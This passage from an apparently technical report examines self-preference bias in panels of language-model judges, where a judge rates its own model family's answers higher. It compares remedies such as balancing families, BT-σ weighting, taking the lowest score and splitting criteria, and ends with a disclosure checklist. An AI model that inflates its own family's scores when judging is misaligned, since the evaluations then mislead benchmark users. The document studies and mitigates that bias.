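where L_f is the family's lift and L̄ is the average lift, here 6.75 points. Gemma gains about 0.6 points of support and Llama loses about 1.3. Llama's own judge does favor it, but too weakly to offset what the other three take away. The estimate is rough because the confidence interval for Llama's lift is wide.

Some judges mark down their own answers, so adding one of them to a panel hurts its own family. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons of nearly equal answers, self-preference ranged from +30.7 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −22.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 13 judges that passed the study's competence test, six clearly favored themselves, four clearly favored others and three were close to neutral.

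Giving each family the same number of judges works best after a pilot has measured how much each judge favors its own family. Every new family also needs its own judge, and a weak model may judge poorly.

### Giving reliable judges more weight

Organizers can also keep every judge and give the more reliable ones more influence. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose a method called BT-σ that estimates reliability without human labels. It extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge its own parameter:

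$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \text{logistic}\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

Here s_i and s_j are the strengths of the two answers, and σ_k describes judge k. A judge with a small σ_k separates good answers from bad ones sharply and consistently, and has more influence on the ranking. The method estimates the strengths and the judges' parameters together from the pairwise verdicts.

Qian and colleagues tested eight small open-weight judges on summaries that people had already rated. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.505 with BT-σ, 0.494 with the same model but equal weights, and 0.452 with simple averaging. Most of the gain over simple averaging therefore came from fitting a common ranking rather than from the weights.

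The weights mainly reflect consistency. They correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge contradicted itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but only at 0.72 with how well the judge agreed with people. A judge that always adds the same bonus to Alder's answers ranks them too high without contradicting itself in this way.

BT-σ might still reduce that judge's influence somewhat, since its verdicts fit the common ranking less well. But it assigns each judge a single σ_k for all its verdicts. With 16 candidates, only 15 of the 120 possible pairs include Alder, so a judge that compares the other 105 fairly could keep a high weight. If its weight on a three-judge panel rises from a third to a half, the share of its favoritism that remains in the panel's results also rises from a third to a half.

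Agreement among judges can't show whether favoritism remains either. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without ground truth, their method can't distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. It also needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which limits it to open-weight models. To detect favoritism, the method would need a separate term for how each judge treats its own family, and the main experiments didn't test for this.

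Weighting by accuracy has a similar problem, because the most accurate judge can also show the most favoritism, as GPT-5 did on LiveCodeBench. In *CAREBench*, which used three judges, calibrated weights gave better agreement with human annotators than equal weights did (0.55 versus 0.50, corrected for chance), although equal weights should be less exposed to self-preference. The comparisons between models were the same with either set of weights.

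A simpler rule takes the lowest score, so that no judge can raise a result above another judge's score. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used the lower of two scores for each example. The GPT judge scored three of the four systems lower on description quality, so its scores probably decided many of the results. Taking the lower score blocks a bonus only when the other judge gives the lower score. If Alder Large should give a 6 but gives a 7, and the other judge also gives a 7, the result rises by the full point.

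### Dropping criteria that divide the judges

On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that removing criteria with low agreement among the twelve judges reduced self-preference. This may be because a judge can more easily favor its own answer when the verdict is close.

Filtering out cases where judges disagree risks removing hard cases too, including strong models' subtle mistakes. On LiveCodeBench, dropping the programs on which the judges averaged below 70% accuracy would remove 65% of GPT-5's failures but only 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. Self-preference might then fall while GPT-5's score became even more inflated.

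The filter also keeps mistakes that all the judges make. When every candidate has failed a criterion, the right verdict is always "fail", so agreement above chance means the judges passed the same failed answers. Pombal and colleagues measured this agreement among the five families' largest judges at 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Using disagreement to choose which verdicts people should review is safer than using it to drop criteria. If organizers drop criteria, they should publish the scores with and without them, and show how many of each candidate's failures this removed.

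### Splitting a judgment into separate parts

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce favoritism in the judge itself. Their judge picks the better of two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that wins at least three wins overall. Making the judge answer several narrow questions is meant to reduce the influence of a familiar style.

Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average across four highly biased judges, and the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Asking them to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict didn't have this effect and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

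LongCat-Flash-Chat accounts for much of the average, with a drop of 69.9%. The other three judges improved by only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the study calculated the 31.5%. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, failed the study's competence test. The paper also describes the original procedure in two ways, as a direct choice between two answers and as separate scores for each answer. If judges originally scored each answer separately, some of the improvement could come from the switch to direct comparison.

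Even if every judge's favoritism fell by 31.5%, the improvement would be modest. On a three-judge panel, one judge's surviving favoritism would fall from 0.33L to about 0.23L, a slightly smaller drop than adding two impartial judges would produce.

Other studies are less encouraging about breaking judgments into parts. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges checked one criterion at a time than when they checked all of them at once. Ansari and colleagues found that judges were no less partial without a rubric, and concluded that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference.

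The topic of a criterion may affect favoritism more than the number of criteria does. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that judges were especially prone to overrate their own answers on criteria about communication, global health and emergency referrals. For emergency referrals, the extra odds of doing so were about twice as high as for criteria without a theme. Organizers could check criteria on these topics by hand first.

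### What published benchmarks say about their own panels

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* says that several judges are essential when the judges are also candidates. It reports how much higher models rated their own outputs on average, but not each model's score with and without its family's judge. Its disqualification rule could also favor families with a judge. An answer that fails to address the user's request counts as inaccurate only if all three judges disqualify it, so one lenient judge can prevent the disqualification of its own family's answer. Disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5%, and the paper doesn't report whether judges did this for their own families.

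Cheng and colleagues explain that the expanded benchmark remains open to new models, including models from families without a judge. Its main score averages four parts. With two judges on the grounding part, half of one judge's favoritism would remain in that part's score and an eighth in the main score.

*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that includes translation, uses three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that are also among the models it tests. It compares each judge's score with the average of the other two on the same answer. Judges scored their own answers 0.035 higher on the benchmark's scale (95% interval 0.014 to 0.056). If the other judges are impartial, about a third of that difference remains in the panel's average.

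*M-GATE* also reports that judges' favoritism toward their own families came almost entirely from the Google judge. Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that comparing judges this way can make leniency look like favoritism. Leniency cancels out in the pooled figure if each judge scores the same number of its own answers, so the pooled figure is better evidence than a single judge's result.

*League of LLMs* (2026) had eight models assess one another on mathematics and programming and found significantly higher scores within the OpenAI family. Those scores could reflect favoritism, better answers or both, so readers would need each judge's scores for each candidate to interpret them.

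### What to disclose

Awuni and colleagues recommend several checks for pairwise panels, including recording how predictable each judge finds each answer. Readers also need enough information to recalculate the results with different judges. A panel's report should include:

- the exact version of every judge, its prompt and settings, and any known links to candidates, such as training on one another's output;
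- the rule for combining verdicts, including ties, weights, barred judges and any correction for strictness;
- each judge's average verdict on each candidate, with the number of answers behind it;
- how often verdicts reversed when the answers changed places;
- each judge's same-family lift with a confidence interval and, if there is an answer key, its error rates on its own and other models' failed answers;
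- every candidate's score with its family's judge on the panel and with an unrelated judge in its place, alongside the tolerance set in advance;
- a comparison with people or an answer key, broken down by candidate family;
- any criteria or answers that the organizers dropped, and how this changed each candidate's score.
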